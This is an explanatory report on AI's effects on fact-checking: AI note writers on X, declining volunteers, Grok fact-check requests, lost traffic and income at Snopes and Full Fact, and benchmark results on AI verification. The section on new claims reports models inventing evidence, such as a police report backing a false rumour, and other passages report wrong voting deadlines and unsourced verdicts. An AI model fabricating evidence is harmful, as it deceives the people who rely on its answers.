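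Neither people nor software get many notes approved on the most divisive claims. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta describes claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. People and AI accounts both wrote notes, but none were approved. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the midterm elections, despite an 86% increase in helpful notes.

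### Volunteers were leaving before AI arrived

Turnover among volunteers has always been high. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, the number of people writing at least one note a month settled at around 40,000 in 2024, after X had opened the programme worldwide. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half.

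Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. Only the last group reached its one-year mark after AI writers had joined, and AI still wrote a small share of visible notes then. Indicator's figures for early drop-out show the same trend. Of the people who first wrote in January 2024, 67% wrote again within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025.

X could replace the volunteers who left while it was still opening the programme to new countries, but it has none left to add. Losing a few of the busiest writers would also hurt the programme more than losing thousands of occasional ones, because the top 1% of writers have produced 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

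AI could still speed up the decline by making volunteers feel that their work is pointless. Li and colleagues listed this among the risks of their own proposal in 2025. If people write notes because they hope to see them published, and most published notes are written by AI, some will give up.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* tests the first half of that argument by comparing people whose first note just reached the score of 0.40 needed for publication with people whose first note just missed it. A note that scores 0.42 is probably not much better than one that scores 0.38, so if the two groups differ in how often they write again, publication is the likely reason. Those whose note was published were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write again, from a base of about 69%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the true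 effect could be zero or very large. An earlier version of the analysis, which Indicator reported in October 2025, had put the effect at 5%.

During a short outage in May 2025, X displayed no notes, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Most contributors carried on, and some may not have noticed the outage, but the drop suggests that many volunteers care whether anyone sees their notes. It doesn't show how they would respond if their chances of having a note displayed fell slowly over several years.

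The trend also differs between languages. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025, while the average number writing in Japanese grew by 8%. AI writers cover some languages much more heavily than others, so comparing languages could help test for displacement. If human notes fell most in the languages where AI writes most, and only after AI arrived there, displacement would be the likely explanation. A similar fall in every language would suggest another cause, such as general fatigue or users asking Grok instead.

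### Who runs the writers and who studies them

For about a year, few people outside X knew who was behind the most successful AI writers. In May 2026, Indicator described them as the work of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street Institute wrote in June that small operators, often individuals, had built the most productive ones. It used this to argue against state regulation of AI, although it also said it couldn't determine who ran the accounts. Miller and colleagues then published the Community Writer's code. They all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. In October, DiResta pointed out that the accounts behind most of the published notes belonged to X.

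X created Community Notes partly so that it would no longer decide what counted as misinformation. But X's software now chooses which posts to address and what to say about them in most of the notes that users see, although no note appears unless human raters approve it. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and one of Miller's co-authors, told Indicator in May that people clearly value the AI notes.

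Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer follows the same rules as any other AI writer and gets its posts from the same public channel. DiResta accepts that the formal rules are equal but argues that outsiders face higher costs. They have to pay to use Grok or search X, while X's engineers can do both for free and can afford tens of thousands of unsuccessful drafts. Many state and local government websites also block bots, including DiResta's own AI writer, so it often can't propose a correction until a journalist or fact-checker has reported what officials said.

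Few of the people who study this system are disinterested. Li and Bakker wrote their 2025 proposal with members of X's staff. DiResta runs a small competitor to the Community Writer. Alexios Mantzarlis, who wrote much of Indicator's coverage and co-wrote *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, was the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network. Their numbers are easier to trust than their positions might suggest, because anyone can repeat the counts using the notes, ratings and algorithm code that X publishes. Meta and TikTok don't publish comparable data, so outsiders would have trouble detecting it if software began to displace volunteers in their programmes.

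## Does asking a chatbot take readers and income from fact-checkers?

Volunteers write crowd notes for free, so AI note writers can replace them without costing them money. Fact-checking organisations have staff to pay, and AI verification could reduce their income in three ways. People who ask a chatbot may stop visiting fact-checkers' websites, which would then earn less from advertising and show appeals for donations to fewer people. Platforms may decide they no longer need to buy fact-checks. Foundations and other donors may decide AI has solved the problem and spend their money elsewhere.

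There is now some direct evidence that fact-checkers are losing visits to chatbots, and this loss gets most of the attention. But most fact-checkers depend on grants and platform contracts, so losing one funder could hurt them far more than a fall in traffic.

### What a lost visit costs

Suppose a newspaper gets 60% of its income from advertising, which rises and falls with visits to its site. If a third of those visits come from search engines and search traffic drops by a third, the newspaper loses about 11% of its visits and nearly 7% of its income. Its owners could respond to a loss like that by closing a fact-checking desk.

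The made-up fact-checking organisation from earlier has an income of $400,000, half of it from Meta. Suppose $20,000 of its income comes from donors who found it through its website, and an 11% fall in visits reduces those donations by 11%. It would lose $2,200, or about half a per cent of its income. If Meta cut its contract by a quarter, the organisation would lose $50,000.

Visits can also affect income indirectly. Before renewing a grant, a foundation may ask how many people an organisation reaches, and someone who never sees the site is unlikely to donate. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* records more than 5,000 donations from the public and 3,958,144 people using its website, or roughly one donation for every 800 people. Many donors were probably regular supporters, so losing 800 passing readers would probably mean losing less than one donation.

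### How many people ask AI about claims

The best counts come from X, where people ask AI questions in public. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine that also answers questions on X. They first counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version of the paper, cited by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check? True!*, puts the number at 1,555,275. Even the lower figure is about 14 times the number of fact-checks that organisations worldwide published a year, which the 2021 estimate put at about 110,000.

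People were still asking Grok to check claims at about the same rate in early 2026. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true", and found 47,899 in January and February. That implies about 8,000 requests a day in total, compared with about 6,400 a day in the period Renault and colleagues studied. The two teams searched for different phrases, so the difference may not be real growth.

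For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the twelve weeks after X let users tag it in March 2025, and used a language model to sort them by purpose. Only 17.8% were requests to verify something. Another 36.6% asked for general information, such as who was in a picture, and the rest included arguments, jokes and requests for images. The verification share is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, perhaps because Bobek and colleagues included every language and judged each request by its purpose.

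They also call the use of Grok shallow because 76.8% of users in their data appeared only once, but this is weak evidence about people's habits. Renault and colleagues' first figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots in 2025, so a sample of 169,137 would miss most of what a regular user asked. Someone who consulted Grok every week could easily appear once or not at all.

Nobody outside the AI companies can count the questions people ask chatbots in private, so outsiders have to rely on surveys. For the Digital News Report 2026, the Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, reports that 10% used one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% called AI their main source. Use was highest among the youngest adults, at 17%. About a third of those who got news from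 chatbots, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, had asked one to assess the reliability of a news source.

### Would these people have read a fact-check?

The requests on X are too few to explain a large fall in fact-checkers' traffic. Even if each of the 1.56 million requests had replaced a visit to a fact-checking site, the visits lost by all English-language fact-checkers combined would equal about 40% of the number of people who used Full Fact's website in 2025. Other users can read Grok's replies, but Bobek and colleagues found that the typical reply had only 44 views. Google's search summaries and private chatbot conversations reach many more people, so they could have a much larger effect.

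Most requests to Grok on X probably didn't replace a visit to a fact-checker's site. Wack and Warren matched their sample to the public record of Community Notes, leaving out deleted posts and replies, which rarely receive notes. Of the remaining 29,294 posts, 84.4% had no note at all and only 3.3% had one on display. Grok usually answered within about a minute, while the notes that did appear typically came more than seven hours after someone first asked Grok.

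These figures show that volunteers left most of the demand unmet. They are less informative about professionals, because Wack and Warren didn't check whether Snopes or Full Fact had written about the same claims. A rumour can have a thorough fact-check on the web even if none of the posts that repeat it has a note.

A better reason to doubt that Grok is taking fact-checkers' readers is that many people ask it about things that are true. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Professional fact-checkers choose their own claims and mostly choose false ones:

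| Who judged the claims | Share judged true |
|---|---|
| Grok, on posts that users asked about | 51.4% |
| Crowd-note writers, on the same set of posts | 27.3% |
| Snopes | 29%, including "mostly true" |
| PolitiFact | 11%, including "mostly true" |
| 39 accredited fact-checking organisations | 8% |

The organisations' share of true verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. X doesn't display notes that say a post is accurate, so the 27.3% in the table never reached the public. Someone who doubts a true post would therefore be unlikely to find confirmation from a professional or a volunteer.

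Grok's verdicts could be wrong, but the even split between true and false posts seems fairly robust. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of 600 requests. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgements as the standard would lower the share of true posts only from 51.4% to 50.2%. However, the two AI systems may make the same mistakes.

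Human fact-checkers could meet this demand for checks on true claims if they chose to. Wisconsin Watch, whose reporters answer readers' questions with a yes or a no, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true. Most fact-checking organisations have limited staff and prioritise claims that could do harm, so a true post that someone doubts is rarely worth two days of a reporter's time. An AI answer to that person probably takes no readers or income from fact-checkers.

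The other half of the demand overlaps much more with fact-checkers' work. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. If Grok convinces someone that a rumour is false, that person has little reason to look for an article about it. A wrong answer can have the same effect. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, although the professionals agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time.

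There is also some evidence that AI answers replace crowd notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project participation in Community Notes without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell significantly below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a trend, and volunteers were already leaving. Bobek and colleagues see Grok and Community Notes as complementary, partly because posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. But comparing posts wouldn't reveal a decline across the platform.

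### Answers that lead nowhere

A chatbot could restore some of the visits that fact-checkers lose to it by linking to the fact-checks it uses, but Grok seldom does so on X. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. The 30.4% includes answers that named an organisation without linking to it, so at least 69.6% of answers had no link. If Grok had relied on a fact-checker's article for one of these, neither the reader nor the fact-checker would know.

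Other systems link more often, as GPT-4o did in DeVerna and colleagues' test, but few people say they often follow such links. The broadest evidence comes from the Reuters Institute, which found that across 27 markets only 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

The percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news. If 4 people in every 100 click regularly and 9 use chatbots for news, then roughly 44% of the users click regularly. The total is low mostly because few people use chatbots for news, not because those who do refuse to click. Chatbot users were also more likely than the others to say they click to verify the news or find out about its source, which makes them the kind of readers a fact-checker would hope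 for.

The 44% is probably too high, because it relies on people's own accounts of their habits. Early users are also unusually interested in news. Among people extremely interested in news, 19% used chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who were not very interested. The share who click may fall if chatbots spread to people who care less about the news.

Search summaries are a more immediate threat, since people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. A Pew Research Center study found that people clicked on links half as often when Google showed an AI summary, according to Daily News' *AI search pushing an already weakened media ecosystem to the brink* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Google showed one for 8% of searches of one or two words but 53% of those with ten or more. People checking a rumour often type long searches, such as "did Katie Hopkins speak in the House of Commons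 this week".

If summaries appear on 53% of these searches and halve the clicks, the sites below them lose about 26% of their clicks. This estimate assumes the summaries cause the whole difference. Google may tend to show them for questions with short answers, where people would have clicked less anyway.

Google also switches the summaries off for some news searches, particularly about breaking news, and shows original reporting instead. This gives new fact-checks some protection, but fact-checks of old, recurring rumours may get none. Two of Full Fact's five most-read articles in 2025 dealt with long-running conspiracy theories that Brigitte Macron and Michelle Obama are men. The two articles had about 127,000 readers in total, and a search summary can debunk either theory in a sentence.

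Comparing France with other countries could help show how much Google's summaries affect search traffic to fact-checkers. In March 2026, France was the only country in the Reuters Institute's survey where Google had not introduced them. If French fact-checking sites had lost as much search traffic by then as similar sites in Spain or Italy, the cause would probably be something other than the summaries.

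### Traffic to fact-checking sites

Google searches sent 33% fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat, reported in TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026). It is uncertain how much of this drop is due to AI. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that direct visits and clicks from other pages on the same site have made up for part of the loss. Most fact-checking organisations are small, so they may have done worse than the average news site.

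Publishers expect the decline to continue. In a survey covered by Press Gazette, they predicted that search traffic would fall by 43% on average over the next three years, and about a fifth of respondents expected to lose more than 75%.

Few fact-checkers publish their own traffic figures. The most direct testimony comes from Snopes, an American site that has long debunked rumours and used to rely mainly on advertising. Its chief executive, Chris Richmond, has written a series of messages to readers about its finances. In one from early 2026, *Snopes has reached 10,000 paying members!*, he attributed the site's difficulties to fewer visitors from search engines because of AI answers, fewer visitors from social media, and lower advertising revenue per visitor because browsers had begun to block the cookies that track people between sites.

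Soon afterwards, in *Snopes reaches 12K paying members, nears break-even point*, Richmond estimated that 15,000 members would cover that year's shortfall in advertising revenue and allow Snopes to break even. Later in the year, Snopes had more than 20,000 members, who supplied over 60% of its revenue. But in *Snopes reaches 20,000 paying members, now primary revenue source*, Richmond reported that traffic had fallen further and that Snopes was still close to breaking even or making a small loss each month. Either advertising revenue had fallen further than Richmond expected or costs had risen.

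Richmond has an obvious interest in telling readers that Snopes needs them, and the messages include no traffic figures and no way to separate AI's effect from that of the other causes. Social media may be a smaller cause for publishers in general than for Snopes, since Press Gazette reports that visits from social networks to publishers' sites were flat or slightly up worldwide in 2025. Still, Snopes is good evidence that an advertising-funded fact-checker can lose enough visitors to threaten its survival.

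Snopes survived by changing its business. In *Snopes breaks 25,000+ paying members, adds deeper investigations*, Richmond describes its first members-only investigation, about claims that Anthony Fauci, the former American health official, had funded the creation of the virus behind COVID-19. It brought in more new members than the site's top three articles of the past year combined. Snopes still publishes its ordinary fact-checks for everyone, but this success gives it a reason to put more of its most ambitious work behind a paywall. The number of fact-checks could then hold steady while some of the best ones are available only to paying members.

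Membership may also help fact-checkers choose better claims to check. A site funded by advertising earns the most from rumours that are already popular, and Richmond says that relying on members lets Snopes spend more time on stories likely to make a difference.

Full Fact's figures are more precise but harder to interpret. Full Fact (2023) reported 5.3 million website users for that year, compared with just under 4 million in 2025, a fall of about 25%. Britain had no general election in either year, so election traffic doesn't explain the fall. But the charity may have changed how it counts users, and it also published fewer fact-checks, with 776 in 2023 and about 643 in 2025. Users per fact-check fell by only about 10%. Publishing less may therefore have caused much of the decline, whereas the usual explanation is that losing readers leads to fewer fact-checks.

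Fact-checkers may also have lost visits because Google stopped highlighting fact-checks in its results, though Google said they hadn't. The change came in the same year that AI summaries spread. Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, told Poynter that Full Fact's articles now risked being "just another result" as the summaries pushed them down the page.

### Larger audiences and lower income

Despite all this, most fact-checkers say they are reaching more people. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 62% of organisations said their audience grew in 2025, 19% said it stayed the same and 13.9% said it shrank. They didn't have to say where that audience was, but the growth probably came largely from social media, since 72.3% named short videos among the most effective ways to reach new people. The share that named long written reports, the kind people find through search engines,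 fell from 24.3% to 18.2%.

The survey doesn't show that visits to websites held up. Fewer than 4 million people visited Full Fact's site in 2025, but it says its posts on four social networks reached over 19 million. Someone who watches a fact-checker's video on TikTok hears the correction but doesn't see the advertisements on the fact-checker's site.

The survey suggests that smaller audiences don't explain most cases of lost revenue. If the same 137 organisations answered both questions, about 62 lost revenue in 2025 and only 19 lost audience, so at least 43 of the 62, or more than two-thirds, lost revenue without reporting a smaller audience. For many of them, a loss of platform funding is a more likely explanation. Of the organisations surveyed, 18.2% said they had lost at least one partnership or funding agreement with a technology company during the year.

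### What platforms and donors might decide

No platform has publicly given AI as its reason for ending a fact-checking contract. Meta uses the fact-checks it buys to label false posts for everyone who sees them. A chatbot like Grok can't replace that, because its replies seldom reach anyone but the person who asked, and the people who most need a correction may never think to ask.

AI could still lower the price of fact-checks without replacing them. A company with a cheaper alternative, even a worse one, can offer its suppliers less. Nothing connects Meta's cheaper contracts outside the United States to AI, and its plan to use crowd notes would have strengthened its bargaining position even without AI. Many of those contracts expire at the end of December 2026. If the next ones are cheaper again, it will be hard to tell whether crowd notes, AI or politics was the reason unless Meta explains.

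AI could increase or reduce donations to fact-checkers. Individual giving has grown while AI answers have spread. Snopes had fewer than 2,400 paying members at the start of 2025 and now has more than 25,000, and Richmond has cited the threat from AI as a reason to join. Full Fact raised over £83,000 in its most successful appeal. These sums are too small to replace a large platform contract, but they suggest that some people value human fact-checking more because of AI.

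Most of the public also doesn't seem to think chatbots have solved the problem. Only 20% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey trust news from AI chatbots. The figure is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. If using chatbots makes people trust them, fewer people could be willing to donate as use spreads, but people who already trusted chatbots may simply have been quicker to try them.

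Foundations matter more than individuals, because grants are the largest source of income for fact-checkers as a whole and a few officials can redirect them. Snopes sought grants before it turned to members and won a few, but Richmond says they weren't enough to break even and were hard to rely on for hiring. Richmond doesn't say why other funders turned Snopes down, or whether AI came up.

After seeing the best models' scores in Rothermel and colleagues' test, a foundation official might reasonably move money from three reporters' salaries to a software grant, expecting the software to correct more falsehoods. The official couldn't learn from the scores alone that fact-checkers had supplied the right answers.

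## Can AI do the original checking itself?

The foundation official might still be right to back software if AI no longer needed fact-checkers. A system that could establish the truth from official records, scientific papers and original footage would lose little if every fact-checking organisation closed. This is the best reply to the worry about erosion, because it would hold even if AI verification took all of the fact-checkers' readers and money.

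AI can now do a large part of the original checking well. The best systems can find and read public documents well enough to judge most claims that those documents settle. There is much less evidence that they can obtain unpublished facts, such as a tenant's name that only a council knows.

### The parts of a fact-check

Researchers who try to automate fact-checking usually divide it into steps. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five for a yearly competition between research teams: deciding whether a claim is worth checking, looking for earlier checks of it, gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and writing the article. None of these steps is about asking people questions. The table below divides evidence gathering into smaller tasks and adds responsibility for the result.

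| Task | What AI can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Monitor far more material than people can | Deciding which claims matter is an editorial choice |
| Matching old checks | Find the right one nearly every time | Somebody has to write the check first |
| Reading records and data | Judge most claims correctly | It can use the wrong year or place, or miss a footnote |
| Tracing images | Find copies, watermarks and earlier uses | Video is harder, and the original may not be online |
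| Telephoning witnesses and officials | Write the questions | People may not answer, or may not trust the caller |
| Obtaining unpublished documents | Draft requests and read what arrives | The holder may refuse or take weeks |
| Answering for errors | Keep a record of its sources | A person or organisation has to take responsibility |

AI is good at matching claims to existing fact-checks, but this doesn't show that it can manage without fact-checkers, because matching depends on their archive. Full Fact's software can also find claims to check, which is better evidence of that. But AI note writers on X often propose notes on posts that raters think don't need one.

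### A claim that public statistics can settle

Suppose the mayor of a made-up city says that burglary has doubled since 2021. The police's annual table gives 4,000 burglaries in 2021 and 5,200 in 2025. That is a rise of 30%, so the claim is false. According to a footnote, the police began counting break-ins at sheds and garages in 2024, and these make up 900 of the 5,200. On the old definition there were 4,300 burglaries in 2025, a rise of only 7.5%. A good fact-checker would also point out that 2021 was a pandemic year, when more people were at home and burglars had fewer chances.

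An AI system with web access can do all of this in minutes from the police table, without an existing fact-check. Its most likely mistakes are missing the footnote and adding something that isn't in the table. Newer models still make the second mistake. *GauntletScore* (2026), a report on an automated checking system, cites a test in which models summarise a document they are given in full. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an error rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

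Voting rules allow a larger test of the same skill because election officials publish the answers. The NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a study of seven AI systems for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers to questions about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which could cause voters to miss them.

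Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each system answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong or out of date about 7% of the time on average. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says the web version gave similar results. Either way, some systems did much better with the same public records, so many of these errors look fixable.

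Voting rules are hard to check because they vary by state, county and precinct and change with every election, as the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out. An AI system can easily find a real official page for the wrong year. The center also examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI platforms sent people to their state's official election website less than half the time. Broader questions may produce more errors. In a test of four leading chatbots reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

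These tests didn't compare AI with people. A volunteer on a telephone helpline would get some deadlines wrong too, so 7% might not be a bad result. But a professional fact-checker would normally have a second person check the deadline before publishing it.

### Claims that are new to the model

Models can remember old answers, so tests are more informative when they use claims from after the models' training ended. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 true and false claims from Chinese rumour-debunking websites. They tested 19 models without web search and split the claims at each model's training cutoff. On average, the models were right on 77.3% of the earlier claims and 70.4% of the later ones. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 86.2% to 76.2%.

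Guo and colleagues also examined nearly 4,900 faulty explanations. The most common fault was made-up evidence, which appeared in about a third of them. According to one rumour, a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model labelled this true, and its explanation mentioned a police report and confirmation from the local government. In fact, the police had investigated and found no such case. A reader checking the rumour would have found this answer more convincing than "true" alone.

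*Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, a 2025 study, found the opposite effect of time. It tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, again without web search. GPT-4o was right on 72.6% of claims from before its training ended and 80.5% of later ones. The researchers suspect that models partly judge claims by their style, such as how formal or detailed they are. They also note that a later claim may concern an earlier event.

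Another possible explanation is that fact-checkers have been publishing fewer "true" verdicts over the years. A model that tends to answer "false" would then score better on recent claims even if it had no more information about them. The Chinese set was less prone to this problem because about half of its claims were true.

GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 73.3% in the multilingual comparison also overstates how well it did. The model gave no verdict on 43% of claims, and the 73.3% can only refer to the rest, so it reached the right verdict on about 42% of all claims. Declining to answer is often sensible for a model without a search engine, but somebody else then has to check those claims.

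Both studies tested models that are now old. In Rothermel and colleagues' test, the best newer systems were right about nine times in ten with web search. Language also seems to matter less than it did. In the multilingual comparison, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 was wrong on half of the Serbian claims but only an eighth of the Dutch ones. Rothermel and colleagues found that most of the newer models did about as well in other languages as in English, although GPT-5.2 was noticeably worse.

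They still don't think the problem is solved. Their main measure penalizes confident wrong answers much more than unsure ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored as if it had reversed one verdict in every 22 and gotten the rest exactly right. They consider one in 40 a reasonable standard, and no model reached it.

Their method may also have made the test easier than a newsroom's work. They used four AI models to interpret each fact-check and discarded claims on which the four disagreed strongly. Of the 25,000 claims they kept, only 94 had no clear answer. Fact-checkers regularly come across claims they can't settle and often don't publish anything about them, so a test built from published fact-checks will contain very few of these claims.

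### Claims that nobody had checked

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had older AI models answer questions about rumours on Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. They split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators then checked each claim against government, company and news pages, rather than starting from published verdicts. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites so that nobody could copy a verdict.

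They asked newer models to label the 1,738 checkable claims as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. These are the macro F1 scores of the two strongest, on a scale where random guessing would get about 0.31:

| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that the annotators relied on | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the page containing that passage | 0.70 | 0.72 |
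| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Public evidence clearly helped, even without a fact-check. The two models scored almost as well when they had to pick the right page out of ten, whereas four smaller models struggled. The better models' weakness was judging the evidence. Even when given the exact passage the annotators had used, they scored well short of perfect.

The test didn't require the models to search the web, and the extracts always included the key passage if there was one. The pages could also have included a newspaper's debunking of the same rumour, because the researchers excluded only two sites. But the third label makes the task harder than choosing between true and false, because a model loses marks for calling a claim false when the annotators thought the evidence was merely missing.

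Claude Sonnet 5 was also less accurate on the claims that mattered most. Given a long extract, it was right on 67% of claims that directly answered the user's question, compared with 77% of those that added supporting detail. An average over all claims would not show this difference.

AI agents that plan their own searches may do better. *DeepFact* (2026) introduces one that checks statements in AI-written research reports. It was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier agent. More searching doesn't always help. When that earlier agent searched more deeply, its accuracy fell slightly, to 68.3%, and its cost per claim rose from 18 to 28 cents.

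### Tracing pictures and video

Some image checks suit software well. For example, the Katie Hopkins pictures contain a watermark that a program can read but a person can't see. Such checks are becoming more important. By the end of 2025, more than a quarter of the fact-checked claims that Rothermel and colleagues collected involved AI-generated media.

Video claims were the hardest kind for almost all the models in the test. Most of the models received only five still frames and a transcript, so they could easily miss a brief edit or a street sign. But the Gemini models could process the whole video and still did worse on video than on pictures.

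Part of the difficulty is deciding what "authentic" means. Rothermel and colleagues had people and AI models rate the same media from the published fact-checks. The people and models agreed 73% of the time on authenticity, but 98% of the time on whether the whole claim was acceptable. A recording of a staged scene may be genuine, and so may a screenshot of a fake picture. Working out that a scene was staged can require finding the person who filmed it.

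### A claim that needs a source who will talk

The Manchester lease claim is harder for AI to check than the burglary claim. Until the council replied to Full Fact, the best answer an AI system could give was that outsiders couldn't tell.

An AI system can learn to reject claims for which it has no source. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged claims about invented people, with a trusted source for only half of those people. Gemini approved only about 2 of roughly 170 lies, but it also rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims, almost exactly those without a source. This caution protects people from false rumours, but it leaves a true claim unconfirmed until somebody publishes evidence for it.

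An AI agent could email the council, but getting an answer would be harder. A press office replies to Full Fact partly because Full Fact will publish the reply or report that the council refused to comment. It has less reason to reply to an unknown program, and if thousands of people's agents asked the same question on the same morning, it would probably ignore them all.

The council could respond to those thousands of emails by putting a statement on its website, where every AI system could read it without needing a fact-checker to obtain it. This could work better than the present arrangement for routine questions. It would work worse when the truth embarrasses the council, because reading a statement gives no chance to ask follow-up questions.

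Witnesses are harder for AI to interview. A nurse who has seen a hospital hide its waiting times may tell a reporter about it after several conversations and a promise not to name them. An AI company would need to persuade the nurse that no record of a call with its AI could reach the hospital, and then protect any record if a court demanded it.

Unpublished documents raise similar problems, but AI can do more of the work. It can draft a freedom of information request and read 800 pages of emails much faster than a reporter. But it can't make the documents arrive sooner. British public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply, and most people will have forgotten the rumour by then.

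It is unclear how many claims need this kind of work. Niwa and colleagues' annotators couldn't settle 559 of the 1,738 checkable claims, or about a third, from the pages they had. A better search would have settled some of those, especially as the researchers had left out PDF files, which governments use for many of their reports. The proportion could also be quite different for the claims that fact-checkers choose. To help answer the question, somebody could sort the claims in Rothermel and colleagues' data by whether the original fact-checker had to contact anyone. If AI did nearly as well on the claims that required contact as on the rest, the case for needing human reporters would be much weaker.

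### Writing the article and answering for it

CheckThat! first asked participants to write full fact-checking articles with citations in 2026. The organisers supply the claim, verdict and evidence, so even a perfect system would only show that AI can write up what a fact-checker has already found. Struß and colleagues say that in earlier tests AI-written articles were considerably worse than experts' articles, mainly because they didn't build a coherent argument from the evidence to the verdict.

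A model can also reach the right verdict for reasons that a human expert didn't use. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares the reasoning of AI models with that of human fact-checkers on scientific claims. Only 19% of the GPT-5 reasoning that the researchers assessed matched the humans' reasoning. Another 63% was different but still fully relevant and sufficient, and the remaining 18% didn't meet that standard.

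Fact-checkers also have to take responsibility for what they publish, which means correcting mistakes openly and may mean defending themselves in court. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 20.4% of organisations had faced lawsuits in 2025. The threat of a lawsuit can make a newsroom too timid, but it also gives it a strong reason to phone someone before accusing them of lying.

Sometimes the evidence changes after a verdict. Lu and Setiawan recall that Facebook was removing posts in April 2020 that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, but began to allow them again in May 2021 because the possibility of a laboratory leak had gained serious attention. A fact-checker can then add a correction to the old article, where later readers will see it. A chatbot may give the new answer to the next person who asks, but it usually won't notify the people it answered earlier.

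Software can make errors easier to find. *GauntletScore* describes a system that stores every intermediate answer with the passage it is based on, so that a person can trace how the system reached a verdict. When someone complains about a verdict, a person still has to review that record and admit any mistake.

### How fact-checkers use AI

Most fact-checkers use AI for parts of the job. In the network's survey, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work in 2025, and another 27.7% had tested them without adopting them. The share that used no AI fell from 20% to 5.1% in a year. Research was the most common use, at 77.4%, followed by translation at 55.5%. Only 30.7% used AI for writing or editing.

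Only 5.8% of the fact-checkers surveyed expected AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years, down from 12.9% a year earlier, while 73% expected it to play a supporting role. Fact-checkers have an interest in believing that they will stay in charge, but they had also used the tools much more by the time they became more sceptical, so experience may have contributed to the change.

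A small experiment by Guo and colleagues supports using AI as an assistant. People with different levels of education judged Chinese claims, half of them from after GPT-4o's training ended. On those newer claims, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. Participants with a master's-level education got 82.0% right with a search engine and 86.7% with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Only three people tested each combination of education and tools, so the difference of nearly five points could be due to chance. The participants also weren't professional fact-checkers.

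Not every newsroom can use these tools. Nearly half of the organisations in the survey named high costs as a barrier, and 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English. AI also gives fact-checkers more to do, and 49.6% called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge.

### What cheaper checking could make up for

The survey gives no figures for how much time or money AI saves, and good measurements are hard to find. The closest figures come from research projects. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three people to read prepared pages and choose a label. *DeepFact* used agents for comparison that cost 18 to 28 cents per claim, about 27 to 42 times less, though the two projects checked different claims.

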